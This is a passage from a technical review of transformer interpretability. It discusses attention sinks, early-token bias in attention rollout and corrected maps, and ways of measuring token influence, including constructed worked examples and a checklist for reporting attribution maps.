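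Oh and Schuler offer another way to keep the attention pattern fixed. They split the model's final scores into a part from each input token and a part that comes from no particular token. Subtracting one token's part and recomputing the probabilities gives that token's influence without altering the input. For OPT-125M on news and other texts, this measure correlated only weakly with attention weights and gradients. It agreed best with attention in the first layer, where each position still contains mostly its own token.

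Both methods leave out a token's effect on the attention weights themselves. A sink with a near-zero value affects the output through those weights, so the methods can assign it almost no influence even if the model depends on it.

Blank-out has the opposite problem with the first token, because it removes the sink as well as the content. If another token takes over as the sink, the output may hardly change, and we would underestimate how much the model depends on having a sink. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) found this in vision transformers, where other tokens developed the very large activations typical of sinks after each sink was masked.

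If no other token takes over as the sink, removing the early tokens may severely damage performance. A language model with a sliding cache works well until the first few tokens drop out of the cache, when its prediction error jumps. Keeping just four initial tokens restores its performance. This shows how much the model depends on its sink, but not that those four tokens contain important information. The result may depend on the type of model, since *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that language models without a causal mask lose little performance when their main sinks are masked.

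For the first token, we should therefore test content and attention separately. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes interventions for image generators that also work in a decoder. To test content, we replace the sink's value with zeros or with the average value of all tokens. To test attention, we add log η to the sink's score before the softmax, with η between 0 and 1. This multiplies the sink's weight by η and then rescales the row. In the example with 0.9 on the sink, η = 0.1 reduces its share to 0.47 and makes the head's output 5.3 times as strong. If only the attention intervention changes the prediction, the token is acting as a sink.

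### Artefact or information flow

These tests help with a disagreement about how to interpret early-token weight. Theoretical work on position bias treats this weight as a property of the model. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, a rollout weight is the probability that the model selects an input token as context, and early tokens get more weight because they reach the output both directly and through later tokens. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) similarly argues that early tokens have more opportunities to influence others. Work on token scoring, such as ZipCache and AhaKV, treats the unequal counts as an error to remove.

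The two sides are mostly answering different questions. The theoretical work is about a token's effect on a prediction, so it is reasonable to keep the early weight there. It is also reasonable to remove that weight for token scoring, which requires a measure of preference rather than total use.

Measured influence gives the theory some support. In the ten decoders that Herasimchyk and colleagues tested, influence was often high at both ends of the text, and the early peak remained at 2,048 tokens, although its size varied. When they made attention stronger or weaker, early influence also changed in the direction the theory predicts.

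Early tokens do have an advantage in these models, but it is much smaller than standard rollout implies. With λ = 1/2, rollout collapses onto the first token, and a deep rollout may give that token 99% of the weight. None of the measured profiles collapsed this way.

The evidence for token scoring has similar limits. Maiorca and colleagues' comparison with the Jacobian supports corrected maps only for tokens at similar positions, so it can't rule out an effect of position.

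*RIFT* finds that the effect of replacing a token hardly depends on its position. The type of intervention may be one reason this differs from Herasimchyk and colleagues' results. A replacement leaves an ordinary token in first place, where it can still serve as the sink, while a zero embedding may disrupt the sink. The studies also used different texts and models, so a direct comparison would need both interventions on the same prompts.

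Even when early influence is real, the mask may not be its only cause. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* describes two-layer networks trained on sequences in which the answer was always at the first or last position. Networks with a position encoding learned to favour both ends, while a network with only the causal mask learned to favour just the beginning. The mask makes an early preference easier to learn, but the training data also help determine whether a model has one.

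### How over-correction hides an instruction

Correcting for early-token bias can easily hide an early token's real influence. Suppose that token 1 in the four-token example is an instruction, and that the model consists of two attention layers that only average the vectors below them. Rollout without a residual path is then exactly right. With attention weights held fixed and input vectors of equal length, removing token 1's vector removes a contribution of 0.44, and removing token 3's removes 0.28. Dividing by the uniform baseline gives 0.84 for token 1 and 1.92 for token 3. The corrected map therefore ranks token 3 well above token 1, although token 1 has the larger effect, so the ratio should not be read as a ranking of influence.

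A baseline from a corpus can hide even more. Take a 1,000-token prompt that begins with a 20-token instruction to answer in French. In this constructed example, we compare the instruction with a 20-token sentence in the middle:

| | Instruction | Middle sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of attention in the map | 15% | 3% |
| Average share at these positions in the corpus | 15% | 1.5% |
| Corrected score (ratio) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
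| Probability of the French answer with the full prompt | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Probability after blanking out the passage | 0.03 | 0.88 |

Every prompt in this corpus starts with an instruction that the model relies on, so the baseline already includes the attention to that instruction. The corrected map gives the instruction an ordinary score and the middle sentence twice that, even though blanking out the instruction changes the answer almost completely. Subtracting the baseline instead gives the same ranking, with 0 for the instruction and 1.5 percentage points for the middle sentence.

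A better baseline would measure the same positions with different content. We could replace the first 20 tokens after any start marker in each corpus prompt with neutral text of the same length. Suppose those positions then receive 5% of the weight on average, mostly because of a sink. The instruction's ratio would become 3.0, and it would rank first. This baseline corrects for the effects of the mask and the sink but keeps the instruction's own contribution.

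### What a published map should report

A reader can judge the early weight in a map only if the publication includes enough detail to reproduce these comparisons:

- The average. Which layers, heads and query positions does the map combine, and does it add, average or multiply them? A rollout also needs its mixing weight.
- The mask. Is it causal, limited to a window of recent tokens, or open over a prefix? Models that mix windowed and full attention need this for each layer, since *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) notes that their windowed layers have no sink on the first token, while their full-attention layers do.
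- The baseline. Its text length, depth and mixing weight should match the map's, and the uncorrected scores should appear next to the corrected ones. For a corpus baseline, readers also need to know how the prompts begin.
- The first token. Was it a special marker or part of the text, and did the map exclude it? If it held 60% of the weight and the remaining scores were rescaled to sum to 1, every other token's score is 2.5 times as large as before.
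- The influence check. This means the method, the output it measured, the number of texts, and the agreement between map and influence among tokens at similar positions. An overall correlation isn't enough, because two scores that both decline through the text will correlate even if they disagree about every token's importance for its position.
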